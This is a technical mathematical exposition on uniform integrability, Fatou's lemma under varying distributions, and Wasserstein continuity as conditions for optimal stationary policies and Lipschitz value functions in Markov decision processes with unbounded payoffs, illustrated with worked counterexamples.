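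The asymptotic and uniform forms are nearly the same condition. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Liang prove in *Fatou's Lemma for Weakly Converging Measures under the Uniform Integrability Condition* (2018) that the asymptotic form holds exactly when the uniform form holds after dropping finitely many terms from the start of the sequence. Their theorem also allows a different function $f_n$ for each distribution.

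To see why, suppose that the asymptotic form holds. Only finitely many terms can have an infinite expectation, because the part of such a term above any $K$ also has infinite expectation. We drop those terms and, for a given $\varepsilon > 0$, choose $K$ so that the upper limit is below $\varepsilon$. For all but finitely many of the remaining terms, the part above $K$ then has an expectation smaller than $\varepsilon$. The exceptions have finite expectations, so a larger $K$ brings the expectations of their parts above it below $\varepsilon$ too, and raising $K$ never increases this expectation for any other term.

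A sequence that satisfies the asymptotic form may satisfy the uniform form only after some terms are dropped. This happens if $\mu_1$ is the distribution of the St Petersburg prize and every later distribution puts all its probability on 0, in which case $\mu_1$ must be dropped. Feinberg and colleagues note that the asymptotic form is typically easier to verify.

### A bounded moment of order above 1

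In practice, people often check uniform integrability through moments. Suppose that for some $p > 1$ the expectation of $|f|^p$ is at most $C$ under every $\mu_n$. Wherever $|f| \ge K$, we have $|f| \le |f|^p/K^{p-1}$, and therefore

$$\int_{\{|f|\ge K\}}|f|\,d\mu_n \le \frac{C}{K^{p-1}},$$

which tends to 0 at the same rate for all $n$.

In the example, the expectation of $v^p$ after action $1/n$ is $n^{p-1}(1-\tfrac1n)$, which stays below 1 for $p = 1$ but grows without limit for every $p > 1$. The drift condition bounds only the expectation of $w$ itself, which corresponds to $p = 1$, and the argument does not work in that case.

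The example has an optimal action if action $1/n$ instead leads to state $n$ with probability $1/n^2$. The expected squared prize is then 1 for every $n$, so prizes of at least $K$ contribute at most $1/K$ to the expected prize. Action $1/n$ is worth $\delta/n$, which tends to 0, the value of action 0. Action 1 is optimal because it leads to state 1 for certain and is worth $\delta$, the same supremum as before.

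A bounded moment of order above 1 is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the actions are $\tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$ and 0, and the jump has probability $1/(n\ln n)$ for $n \ge 2$. The expectation of $v^p$ is $n^{p-1}/\ln n$, which is unbounded for every $p > 1$. But the expected prize is $1/\ln n$, which tends to 0, so uniform integrability holds. Le (2026), in *Graphical stability of set-valued integrals under measure perturbations*, cites de la Vallée-Poussin's criterion that a function $f$ is uniformly integrable if and only if the expectation of $\Phi(|f|)$ is bounded for some convex function $\Phi$ with $\Phi(t)/t \to \infty$. Here $\Phi(t) = t\ln t$ works, because its expectation is 1 for every $n$.

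| Probability of reaching state $n$ | Value of action $1/n$ | Supremum over $n$ of the expected prize from prizes of at least 100 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac1n(1-\tfrac1n)$ | $\delta(1-\tfrac1n)$ | 1 | none |
| $1/(n\ln n)$, $n \ge 2$ | $\delta/\ln n$ | 0.22 | 1/2 |
| $1/n^2$ | $\delta/n$ | 0.01 | 1 |

The autoregressive example of the previous section satisfies this condition. There $s' = 0.8s + a + \xi$, where $a$ is between $-1$ and $1$ and $\xi$ is standard normal noise, so the expected square of the next state is at most $(0.8|s|+1)^2 + 1$, which is bounded near every state. From $s = 0$ this bound is 2, so values of $|s'|$ of at least $K$ contribute at most $2/K$ to $E|s'|$ for every action.

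### Fatou's lemma when the distributions vary

Fatou's lemma, a standard result about integrals, concerns non-negative functions $f_n$ and a single distribution. The expectation of their lower limit is at most the lower limit of their expectations. In a decision problem the distribution changes too, because each action has its own. For distributions $\mu_n$ that converge weakly to $\mu$ on a metric space, Feinberg, Kasyanov and Liang prove that

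$$\int \underline f\,d\mu \ \le\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\int f_n\,d\mu_n$$

if the negative parts of the $f_n$ are asymptotically uniformly integrable. Here $\underline f(s)$ is the lower limit of $f_n(s')$ as $n$ grows and $s'$ approaches $s$. The functions may be unbounded in both directions, provided that the integrals exist. They first wanted such a lemma for decision processes with the long-run average criterion, which ranks policies by cost per period instead of by a discounted sum and is the subject of *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (2012).

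In Fatou's lemma for weakly converging probabilities, the lower limit has to be taken over nearby states as well as over $n$. *Fatou's Lemma for Weakly Converging Probabilities* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk, 2012) gives an example that shows why. Let $\mu_n$ put all its probability on the point $1/n$, and let every $f_n$ be the function that is 1 at 0 and 0 elsewhere. The $\mu_n$ converge weakly to the distribution concentrated on 0. Every expectation $\int f_n\,d\mu_n$ is 0, but the ordinary lower limit of the $f_n$ at 0 is 1, so the inequality would be $1 \le 0$. With nearby states included, the lower limit at 0 is 0 and the inequality holds.

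The ordinary lower limit is enough if, for each state $s$ and each $\varepsilon > 0$, $s$ has a neighbourhood in which no $f_n$ falls more than $\varepsilon$ below $f_n(s)$. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Liang (2019), in *Fatou's Lemma in Its Classic Form and Lebesgue's Convergence Theorems*, call such a sequence lower semi-equicontinuous. If all the $f_n$ are the same lower semicontinuous function $f$, the lower limit is $f$.

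For maximisation we need the same result with the signs reversed. Let $f$ be upper semicontinuous, let its positive part $f^+ = \max(f,0)$ be asymptotically uniformly integrable, and suppose that $\int f\,d\mu$ exists. Then

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\int f\,d\mu_n \le \int f\,d\mu.$$

The proof caps $f$ at a level $K > 0$. Since $f$ exceeds the cap only where $f > K$,

$$\int f\,d\mu_n \le \int \min(f,K)\,d\mu_n + \int_{\{f>K\}} f\,d\mu_n.$$

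The capped function $\min(f,K)$ is upper semicontinuous and bounded above, so approximating it by bounded continuous functions, as in the bounded case, shows that $\limsup_n \int\min(f,K)\,d\mu_n \le \int\min(f,K)\,d\mu \le \int f\,d\mu$. The upper limit of $\int f\,d\mu_n$ therefore exceeds $\int f\,d\mu$ by at most the upper limit of the last term, which tends to zero as $K \to \infty$ by uniform integrability.

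If the $f_n$ themselves are asymptotically uniformly integrable, and $f_n(s')$ converges as $n \to \infty$ and $s' \to s$ for $\mu$-almost every $s$, then $\int f_n\,d\mu_n$ converges to the expectation of the limit under $\mu$. This dominated convergence result follows from applying the lemma to both $f_n$ and $-f_n$, which bounds the limit of the expectations from both sides. In particular, the expectation of a continuous, uniformly integrable function of the next state is continuous in the state and action.

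### When the condition fails or is not needed

Without control of the negative parts, Fatou's inequality can fail. In another example from the 2012 paper by Feinberg and colleagues, $f(s) = -1/s$ for $0 < s \le 1$. The distribution $\mu_n$ puts probability $1/(2\sqrt n)$ on the interval from $1/(2n)$ to $1/n$ and the rest on the interval from $\tfrac12$ to 1, spread evenly within each. The probability of every event converges, and the expectation of $f$ under the limit distribution is $-1.39$. But the expectation under $\mu_n$ is about $-8.2$ for $n = 100$ and $-70.7$ for $n = 10{,}000$, and it tends to $-\infty$ because the probability near 0 shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ while the losses there grow like $n$.

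Expectations can converge without uniform integrability, however, if gains and losses cancel. In an example that the 2018 paper by Feinberg and colleagues adapts from Kamihigashi, the distribution is uniform on $[-1,1]$ for every $n$, up to a constant factor. The function $f_n$ is $-n$ on $[-1/n, 0)$, $n$ on $(0, 1/n]$ and 0 elsewhere. Every $f_n$ has expectation 0, and so does the limit. But for any threshold $K > 0$, losses of size $K$ or more contribute the same nonzero amount to the expectation for every $n \ge K$, so uniform integrability fails. The converse of dominated convergence, which holds for non-negative functions, therefore fails for functions that take both signs.

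The same example separates uniform integrability from an older sufficient condition, which asks for functions $g_n \le f_n$, called minorants, such that

$$-\infty < \int \overline g\,d\mu \ \le\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\int g_n\,d\mu_n,$$

where $\overline g(s)$ is the upper limit of $g_n(s')$ as $n$ grows and $s'$ approaches $s$.

In the cancelling example $g_n = f_n$ works, although uniform integrability fails. Feinberg and colleagues also give an example where uniform integrability holds but no minorants exist. Let $\mu_n$ be uniform on $[0,1/n]$, and let $f_n$ be $-1$ on the first half of that interval, $-2$ on the next quarter, $-3$ on the next eighth, and so on. For every $n$, values of $-K$ or below contribute $(K+1)/2^{K-1}$ in size to the expectation, which is about 0.02 for $K = 10$, so uniform integrability holds. In the limit all the probability sits at 0, where the upper limit of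 any candidate minorants would have to be some finite number $G$. But $f_n$ lies well below $G$ with a probability that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, and $g_n$ can't exceed $f_n$. The expectations of $g_n$ therefore stay below $G$ by a fixed amount, and the minorant condition fails.

Their last counterexample shows that the upper limit in the minorant condition cannot be replaced by a lower limit. Let $\mu$ have density $2^{-s}$ on $[0,\infty)$, with total mass $1/\ln 2$, and let $f_n$ be $-2^n$ on $[n,n+1)$ and 0 elsewhere. As $n$ increases by 1, the loss doubles and the measure of the interval where it occurs halves, so $\int f_n\,d\mu \approx -0.72$ for every $n$. But the $f_n$ converge to 0, so Fatou's inequality fails, since it would require $0 \le -0.72$. The weakened condition still holds for a $g_n$ that subtracts from $f_n$ a rapidly alternating function on $[0,2]$. For each $n$,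 this function is positive on only half of the interval, but the lower limit of $g_n$ is the same as if it were positive on the whole interval. The resulting slack exactly covers the loss of 0.72 that disappears in the limit of the $f_n$.

### Why only large gains can destroy a maximum

Suppose that state $n$ in the first example has payoff $-n$ instead of $n$. Action $1/n$ is then worth $-\delta(1-\tfrac1n)$, and action 0 is still worth 0. The expectation again jumps at the limit, but upwards, so action 0 attains the maximum. Only large gains that vanish at the limit can remove a maximum, because large losses that vanish there make the limit action better than nearby actions. The reversed lemma therefore requires uniform integrability only of $f^+$.

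*On the expected total reward with unbounded returns for Markov decision processes* (Dufour and Genadot, 2017) also relaxes the continuity of $f$. It proves the reversed inequality if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a closed set on which $f$ is upper semicontinuous and bounded above, and outside which the probability and the expected gains are both below $\varepsilon$ for all $n$. $f$ may take the value $-\infty$.

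### From the lemma to an optimal stationary policy

The lemma supplies the step that was missing from the weighted contraction argument. Assume the following.

- The action sets $A(s)$ are non-empty and compact, and they do not suddenly lose actions at a limit.
- The payoff $r$ is upper semicontinuous, and transitions are weakly continuous.
- A continuous weight function $w \ge 1$ satisfies $|r(s,a)| \le Mw(s)$ and the drift condition $\int w\,dQ(\cdot|s,a) \le \lambda w(s)$ with $\delta\lambda < 1$.
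- Whenever $(s_k,a_k) \to (s,a)$, the weight $w$ is uniformly integrable with respect to the distributions $Q(\cdot|s_k,a_k)$.

Then the Bellman equation has exactly one $w$-bounded solution, this solution is the value function, and some stationary policy is optimal.

To prove this, let $v$ be upper semicontinuous with $|v| \le cw$ for some $c > 0$. Where $v^+$ is at least $K$, the weight $w$ is at least $K/c$, so the part of the expectation of $v^+$ above $K$ is at most $c$ times the part of the expectation of $w$ above $K/c$. Hence $v^+$ inherits uniform integrability from $w$. The reversed lemma then shows that, as $(s_k,a_k) \to (s,a)$, the upper limit of $\int v\,dQ(\cdot|s_k,a_k)$ is at most $\int v\,dQ(\cdot|s,a)$. In other words, the expected future value is upper semicontinuous in state and action, and so is

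$$h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \delta\int v\,dQ(\cdot|s,a).$$

The compactness argument for bounded payoffs now applies unchanged, so at each state some action attains the maximum, and $Tv$ is again upper semicontinuous.

The operator $T$ thus maps the $w$-bounded upper semicontinuous functions into themselves. This class is closed in the weighted norm, because convergence of $v_n$ in that norm is uniform convergence of $v_n/w$, and $w$ is continuous. Since $T$ is a contraction of modulus $\delta\lambda$, its unique fixed point, $v^*$, lies in the class by Banach's theorem.

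The remaining step is to pick a maximising action at every state in a measurable way. Bäuerle and colleagues state a selection theorem for this. If the action sets are compact and $h$ is measurable and upper semicontinuous in the action, then the maximum is a measurable function of the state, and some measurable function $f^*$ picks an action that attains it. The policy $f^*$ is greedy for $v^*$, and the drift condition makes the tail $\delta^n E[v^*(s_n)]$ vanish under $f^*$, so $f^*$ is optimal by the verification theorem.

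Bäuerle and colleagues replace the last condition in the list with the assumption that $\int w\,dQ(\cdot|s,a)$ is continuous in $(s,a)$. The two assumptions are equivalent here, because the expectations of a non-negative continuous function converge exactly when it is asymptotically uniformly integrable, and the drift condition keeps all the expectations finite. In the first example, the expected weight tends to 2 as the action $1/n$ tends to 0, but it is 1 at action 0. No other weight makes it continuous. If $n \le Mw(n)$ for every $n$, the prize states add at least $\tfrac1M(1-\tfrac1n)$ to the expected weight after action $1/n$, and this contribution disappears at action 0.

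The condition concerns only one step of the process and only converging states and actions. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) instead requires the weight to be uniformly integrable over all policies. For $w(s) = 1+|s|$ on the real line, weak continuity and this condition together are equivalent to continuity of the transition law in Wasserstein distance.

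## What does continuity in Wasserstein distance add?

Weak continuity ignores a tiny probability of landing very far away. This is why there is no best action in the example where action $1/n$ leads to a prize of $n$ with probability $\tfrac1n(1-\tfrac1n)$. Wasserstein distance measures both how much probability moves and how far. A transition law that is continuous in this distance is weakly continuous and also has the uniform integrability that rules out such examples, as long as payoffs grow no faster than distance. One can often compute the distance from a model's equations, and a bound on it limits how steep the value function can be.

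### The distance and its dual form

Let $d(s,t)$ be the distance between states $s$ and $t$, and let the state space be complete and separable, as the real line is. A coupling of two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is a pair of random states $(X,Y)$ in which $X$ has distribution $\mu$ and $Y$ has distribution $\nu$. The two may depend on each other in any way. The Wasserstein distance is the least expected distance that couplings can achieve:

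$$W_1(\mu,\nu) = \inf_{(X,Y)} E[d(X,Y)].$$

$W_1$ is also called the earth mover's distance (*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are heaps of earth, $W_1$ is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the weight moved times the distance it is moved.

The dual form uses functions instead of couplings. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $k$ if $|f(s)-f(t)| \le k\,d(s,t)$ for all states. Then

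$$W_1(\mu,\nu) = \sup\left\{\int f\,d\mu - \int f\,d\nu \;:\; f \text{ has Lipschitz constant } 1\right\}.$$

*A Fenchel-Moreau-Rockafellar type theorem on the Kantorovich-Wasserstein space* (Laschos, Obermayer and colleagues, 2018) builds on this formula to study decision problems with hidden states. One half of the formula is immediate, because for any coupling $(X,Y)$ and any $f$ with Lipschitz constant 1, the difference of the integrals is $E[f(X)-f(Y)]$, which is at most $E[d(X,Y)]$. So every coupling gives an upper bound on $W_1$ and every such $f$ gives a lower bound, and when the two bounds are equal, they equal $W_1$.

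In the autoregressive example, the next state is $s' = \rho s + a + \sigma\xi$, where $\xi$ is normal noise. If we use the same noise starting from $s$ with action $a$ and from $t$ with action $b$, the next states always differ by $|\rho(s-t)+a-b|$, so the Wasserstein distance between their distributions is at most this number. The test function $f(x) = x$ or $f(x) = -x$ gives the same number as a lower bound, so the distance equals it.

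In the example with vanishing prizes, action 0 leads to state 0 for certain, so there is only one coupling. It moves probability $\tfrac1n(1-\tfrac1n)$ over a distance of $n$, and the distance between the two distributions is

$$W_1 = n\cdot\tfrac1n\left(1-\tfrac1n\right) = 1-\tfrac1n.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, less than a thousandth of the probability moves, yet the Wasserstein distance is 0.999. The distributions converge weakly, but their Wasserstein distance from the limit tends to 1.

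### Convergence in distance is weak convergence plus convergence of first moments

Fix a state $s_0$ and consider distributions $\mu_n$ and $\mu$ under which the expected distance from $s_0$ is finite. A function $f$ has linear growth if $|f(s)| \le C(1+d(s_0,s))$ for some $C$. The following statements are equivalent.

- $W_1(\mu_n,\mu) \to 0$.
- $\mu_n$ converges weakly to $\mu$, and the expected distance from $s_0$ converges too.
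- $\mu_n$ converges weakly to $\mu$, and the distance from $s_0$ is asymptotically uniformly integrable.
- $\int f\,d\mu_n \to \int f\,d\mu$ for every continuous $f$ of linear growth.

Suppose that $W_1(\mu_n,\mu) \to 0$. By the dual form, expectations converge for every function with a finite Lipschitz constant. The distance $d(s_0,\cdot)$ has Lipschitz constant 1, so its expectation converges. For weak convergence, take a bounded continuous $f$ and let

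$$f_k(s) = \inf_t\{f(t) + k\,d(s,t)\}.$$

The function $f_k$ has Lipschitz constant $k$ and increases to $f$ as $k$ grows. So the lower limit of $\int f\,d\mu_n$ is at least $\int f_k\,d\mu$ for every $k$, and therefore at least $\int f\,d\mu$. The same argument for $-f$ bounds the upper limit.

Conversely, suppose that $\mu_n$ converges weakly and the expected distance from $s_0$ converges. Skorokhod's representation theorem provides random states $X_n$ and $X$ with distributions $\mu_n$ and $\mu$ such that $X_n \to X$ with probability 1. By the triangle inequality, $d(X_n,s_0) + d(X,s_0) - d(X_n,X)$ is never negative, and it converges to $2d(X,s_0)$. Fatou's lemma gives

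$$2E[d(X,s_0)] \le 2E[d(X,s_0)] - \limsup_{n\to\infty} E[d(X_n,X)].$$

So $E[d(X_n,X)] \to 0$, and since $(X_n,X)$ is a coupling, $W_1(\mu_n,\mu) \to 0$. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) proves this step with Scheffé's lemma instead. For distributions on the real line, one can construct the $X_n$ directly by drawing a single uniform random number and taking the corresponding quantile of each distribution. *Alternate definitions of Gini, Hoover and Lorenz measures of inequalities* (2024) uses quantiles this way.

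The remaining equivalences follow from the previous section. Given weak convergence, the expectations of a non-negative continuous function converge exactly when the function is asymptotically uniformly integrable. If the distance is asymptotically uniformly integrable, so is every continuous function of linear growth, and its expectations therefore converge. Conversely, bounded continuous functions and the distance itself have linear growth, so convergence of expectations for all continuous functions of linear growth implies weak convergence and convergence of the expected distance.

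If distances between states are bounded, every function of linear growth is bounded, and Wasserstein convergence is the same as weak convergence. *Average Cost Optimality of Partially Observed MDPs* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2024) uses Wasserstein distance as a metric for weak convergence on a compact state space.

### A continuous value function and an optimal policy

We call the transition law Wasserstein continuous if $W_1(Q(\cdot|s_k,a_k),\,Q(\cdot|s,a)) \to 0$ whenever $(s_k,a_k) \to (s,a)$. The equivalence then implies that $\int f\,dQ(\cdot|s,a)$ is continuous in $(s,a)$ for every continuous $f$ of linear growth.

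Suppose that the payoff is continuous, that the weight $w(s) = 1+d(s_0,s)$ satisfies the payoff bound and the drift condition, and that the action sets are non-empty, compact and vary continuously with the state. Then the value function is continuous, it is the only solution of the Bellman equation with linear growth, and some stationary policy is optimal. As before, the action sets must not suddenly lose actions at a limit. Continuity also requires that they not suddenly gain any, meaning that if $s_k \to s$, every action in $A(s)$ is the limit of some actions $a_k \in A(s_k)$.

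To prove this, let $v$ be continuous with linear growth. The function $h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \delta\int v\,dQ(\cdot|s,a)$ is continuous, so some action $a^*$ attains its maximum at $s$, and $Tv$ is upper semicontinuous as in the earlier proofs. If $s_k \to s$, choose $a_k \in A(s_k)$ with $a_k \to a^*$. Then $(Tv)(s_k) \ge h(s_k,a_k) \to h(s,a^*) = (Tv)(s)$, so $Tv$ is also lower semicontinuous. Thus $T$ maps the continuous functions of linear growth into themselves. This class is closed in the weighted norm, so it contains the fixed point of the contraction. Selecting a measurable maximiser and applying the verification theorem completes the proof.

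The condition on gaining actions matters only for continuity of the value. If the payoff is $a$, states below 1 allow only action 0, and state 1 allows any action in $[0,1]$, then the value jumps up at 1, but an optimal policy still exists.

Anderson and colleagues assume weakly continuous transitions in their existence theorem for bounded payoffs. When payoffs may grow linearly, they also require the transitions to be continuous in $W_1$ and to have finite first moments. Payoffs in their model can also depend on the next state, and Wasserstein continuity keeps the expected payoff continuous in that case, by the dominated convergence result for varying distributions.

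### Checking the condition from the equations of a model

Many models have the form $s' = F(s,a,\xi)$, where the noise $\xi$ has the same distribution in every period. Using the same noise on both sides gives a coupling, so

$$W_1\big(Q(\cdot|s,a),\,Q(\cdot|t,b)\big) \le E\big[d\big(F(s,a,\xi),F(t,b,\xi)\big)\big].$$

*Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021) points out that if $F$ is continuous in the state and action, the transition kernel is weakly continuous, and also Wasserstein continuous if the state space is compact. If $F$ has Lipschitz constant $\alpha$ in the state-action pair, the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions from two pairs is at most $\alpha$ times the distance between the pairs, even if the state space is not compact.

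On an unbounded space, continuity of $F$ is enough if there is also an integrable bound, meaning a function $g$ with $E[g(\xi)] < \infty$ such that $d(s_0,F(s,a,\xi)) \le g(\xi)$ for all state-action pairs near the limit. Dominated convergence then makes the right-hand side above tend to 0. Continuity alone is not enough for the vanishing prizes. They are generated by an $F$ with $\xi$ uniform on $[0,1]$, where action $1/n$ leads to state $n$ when $\xi < \tfrac1n(1-\tfrac1n)$ and to state 0 otherwise. For every $\xi > 0$, the next state is 0 once $n$ is large enough, so $F$ is continuous at action 0. But $g(\xi)$ would have to be about $1/\xi$ for small $\xi$, and the expectation of $1/\xi$ is infinite.

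### The older requirement and setwise continuity

Before the condition was stated in terms of Wasserstein distance, Onésimo Hernández-Lerma and Jean Bernard Lasserre (1999) required the expected weight $\int w\,dQ(\cdot|s,a)$ to be continuous in the action at each state. Laschos and colleagues adopt this assumption for $w = 1 + k\,d(s_0,\cdot)$, with $k > 0$.

The two conditions agree whenever $w$ is continuous and grows like the distance, meaning that

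$$c\,(1+d(s_0,s)) \le w(s) \le C\,(1+d(s_0,s))$$

for some positive $c$ and $C$. Take state-action pairs that converge, with transitions that converge weakly. The expected weight converges exactly when $w$ is asymptotically uniformly integrable. By the two inequalities, this happens exactly when the distance is, and the equivalence theorem turns that into convergence in $W_1$. So weak continuity plus continuity of the expected weight is Wasserstein continuity. If one asks for continuity only in the action, the equivalence holds at each fixed state. That is enough for a maximum to exist there, but it does not make the value function continuous.

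Both inequalities are necessary. If $w = 1+\sqrt{s}$, the expected weight of the vanishing prizes is continuous, but their $W_1$ distance from the limit tends to 1. If $w = 1+s^2$ and the probability of reaching state $n$ is $1/n^2$, the $W_1$ distance is $1/n$, which tends to 0, but the expected weight drops by 1 at the limit.

A change of metric removes the restriction on $w$. For any continuous weight, define

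$$d_w(s,t) = \min\{d(s,t),1\} + |w(s)-w(t)|.$$

The same sequences of states converge under $d_w$ as under $d$, and $w$ grows like the distance $d_w$. Weak continuity with a continuous expected weight is therefore always Wasserstein continuity for a suitable metric. Using the older form loses no generality.

Work in the tradition of Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre often combines a condition on the expected weight with setwise continuity, meaning that the probability of every event varies continuously with the action. Setwise and Wasserstein continuity do not imply each other. The vanishing prizes are setwise continuous but not Wasserstein continuous. If the next state equals the action, Wasserstein continuity holds, because actions $1/n$ and 0 lead to point masses $1/n$ apart, but setwise continuity fails. *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic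 Control* (2020) uses the same point masses to show that uniform convergence of probabilities over all events is too strong an assumption for deterministic systems.

| Condition on transitions | Expectations vary continuously for | Vanishing prizes | Next state equals action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak continuity | bounded continuous functions | holds | holds |
| Setwise continuity | bounded measurable functions | holds | fails |
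| Wasserstein continuity | continuous functions of linear growth | fails | holds |
| Weak continuity and continuous expected weight | continuous functions that a multiple of $w$ bounds | fails if $w(n) \ge cn$ | holds |
| Setwise continuity and continuous expected weight | measurable functions that a multiple of $w$ bounds | fails if $w(n) \ge cn$ | fails |

*Operator-Theoretic Foundations and Policy Gradient Methods for General MDPs with Unbounded Costs* (2026) treats several of these conditions as cases of a single condition. Total variation distance, Wasserstein distance and the standard metrics for weak convergence all measure the largest difference between a function's expectations under two distributions, and they differ only in the class of functions considered. The paper assumes continuity in the distance defined by a general class and proves that an optimal stationary policy exists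 with unbounded costs.

### Quadratic payoffs and $W_2$

When payoffs grow like the square of the distance, continuity in $W_1$ is too weak to guarantee an optimal policy. In a modified version of the example, action $1/n$ leads to state $n$ with probability $\tfrac{1}{n^2}(1-\tfrac1n)$, and state $n$ has payoff $n^2$. The probability now shrinks fast enough for the $W_1$ distance to the limiting transition law to tend to 0, but the expected payoff is still $1-\tfrac1n$, and no action attains the supremum.

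The remedy is a distance that penalises long moves more heavily:

$$W_2(\mu,\nu) = \left(\inf_{(X,Y)} E[d(X,Y)^2]\right)^{1/2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, the modified example gives these numbers.

| Action | Probability of a prize | $W_1$ from action 0 | $W_2$ from action 0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 1/10 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 1/100 | 0.000099 | 0.0099 | 0.995 | 0.891 |
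| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing 2 by any $p \ge 1$ defines $W_p$. *Characterization of probability distribution convergence in Wasserstein distance by L^p-quantization error function* (2018) recalls that convergence in $W_p$ is equivalent to weak convergence together with convergence of the expected $p$-th power of the distance from $s_0$. Under continuity in $W_2$, every continuous function of at most quadratic growth therefore has a continuous expectation, and the existence proof above works with the weight $1+d(s_0,s)^2$.

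The moment check for uniform integrability also works for $W_p$. *Toscani-Fourier Distance on Probability Measures* (2026) shows that weak convergence implies convergence in $W_p$ if the expected $\gamma$-th power of the distance from a fixed point stays below some $M$ for a $\gamma > p$. Distances above $R$ then contribute at most $MR^{p-\gamma}$ to the expected $p$-th power. In the autoregressive example with $\sigma = 1$ and actions between $-1$ and $1$, the fourth moment of the next state from $s = 0$ is $a^4+6a^2+3$, which is at most 10. So next states more than 10 away from 0 contribute at most 0.1 to the second moment, whatever the action.

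### How steep the value function can be

Continuity sets no limit on how fast the value changes between nearby states. Lipschitz constants do. Suppose that every state has the same compact action set, that payoffs and transitions are continuous in the action (transitions in $W_1$), and that for all states and actions

$$|r(s,a)-r(t,a)| \le L_r\,d(s,t), \qquad W_1\big(Q(\cdot|s,a),Q(\cdot|t,a)\big) \le L\,d(s,t).$$

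If $\delta L < 1$, then $v^*$ has Lipschitz constant at most

$$\frac{L_r}{1-\delta L}.$$

The Lipschitz bounds also supply the growth conditions. At the single state $s_0$, payoffs and the expected distance of the next state from $s_0$ are continuous in the action, so over the compact action set they stay below some numbers $R$ and $b$. Elsewhere,

$$|r(s,a)| \le R + L_r\,d(s_0,s), \qquad \int d(s_0,\cdot)\,dQ(\cdot|s,a) \le b + L\,d(s_0,s).$$

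These are the payoff bound and the drift condition with an added constant. Since $\delta L < 1$, as the drift condition requires, value iteration from zero converges to $v^*$ and an optimal stationary policy exists.

Suppose that $f$ has Lipschitz constant $k$. By the dual form, the expectations of $f$ after action $a$ from $s$ and from $t$ differ by at most $kL\,d(s,t)$. So $r(s,a) + \delta\int f\,dQ(\cdot|s,a)$ changes by at most $(L_r+\delta Lk)\,d(s,t)$ between the two states, for every action. The maximum over actions changes by no more than that, so $Tf$ has Lipschitz constant at most $L_r + \delta L k$. If $k \le L_r/(1-\delta L)$, this is again at most $L_r/(1-\delta L)$. The zero function has Lipschitz constant 0, so every iterate starting from it satisfies the bound, and so does their limit.

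The bound can be exact. In the autoregressive example, $L_r = 1$ and $L = \rho$, so for $\rho = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.9$ the bound is $1/(1-0.72) \approx 3.57$, which equals the slope of $v^*$.

For a fixed policy the corresponding result is more demanding. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a bound in which the policy itself must be Lipschitz, with constant $L_\pi$:

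$$\frac{L_r + L_\pi L_r^a}{1-\delta(L+L_\pi L^a)},$$

where $L_r^a$ and $L^a$ are the Lipschitz constants of payoffs and transitions in the action. The value of a policy that switches actions abruptly may jump, but where an optimal policy switches, the two actions are equally good. The formula can also be needlessly pessimistic. Suppose the decision maker in the autoregressive example pushes the state back towards 0 by $|s|$ or by 1, whichever is smaller. Then $\delta(L+L_\pi L^a) = 0.9 \cdot 1.8 = 1.62$, and the formula does not apply. Yet the policy never moves two states further apart than 0.8 times their original distance, because the push offsets part of the persistence.

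When the available actions depend on the state, the bound gains a similar term. *Lipschitz Continuity of Value Functions in Markovian Decision Processes* (Hinderer, 2005) compares action sets by the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that a point of either set can be from the other set. If this distance is at most $L_A\,d(s,t)$, each action at $s$ can be matched to a nearby action at $t$, so the proof above still works and the last formula holds with $L_A$ in place of $L_\pi$. For example, suppose $s' = 0.8s+a$ with $|a| \le 0.1|s|$, and the payoff is $s$. Then $L_A = 0.1$ and the bound is $1/(1-0.81) = 5.26$, which is exact because the value is $5.26s$ for positive $s$. If $|a|$ can instead be as large as $|s|$, the state can grow by a factor of 1.8 per period, and the value is infinite.

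### When $\delta L$ is 1 or more

Wang and Blanchet (2026), in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*, show with an example that the condition $\delta L < 1$ cannot simply be dropped. The state lies in $[0,1]$ and doubles each period until it reaches 1, where it stays. Let $\delta = 2^{-1/2}$, and let the payoff be 0 for states up to $\tfrac12$ and $\sqrt{s}-\sqrt{1/2}$ above. The payoff is Lipschitz, and so is the transition, with constant $L = 2$, so $\delta L \approx 1.41$. The value function is $\sqrt{s}$, since $\sqrt s = r(s) + \delta\sqrt{\min(2s,1)}$. It is continuous, but its average slope between 0 and $s$ is $1/\sqrt{s}$, which grows without bound as $s$ approaches 0, so it is not Lipschitz. This happens because doubling separates nearby states faster than discounting shrinks the difference in their payoffs.

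How much smoothness survives depends on $\delta$ and $L$. Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, study fixed policies on state spaces where distances have an upper bound. When $L > 1/\delta$, they bound the difference between two values by a multiple of $d(s,t)^\beta$ with

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln L}.$$

For the doubling example, $\beta = \tfrac12$, which matches the square root. At $L = 1/\delta$, every exponent below 1 works. The proof lets the distance between two paths grow by the factor $L$ each period until it reaches the upper bound on distances, then uses that bound from then on. On an unbounded space, no such bound limits the growth, and the value can be infinite, as in the autoregressive example when $\delta\rho \ge 1$.

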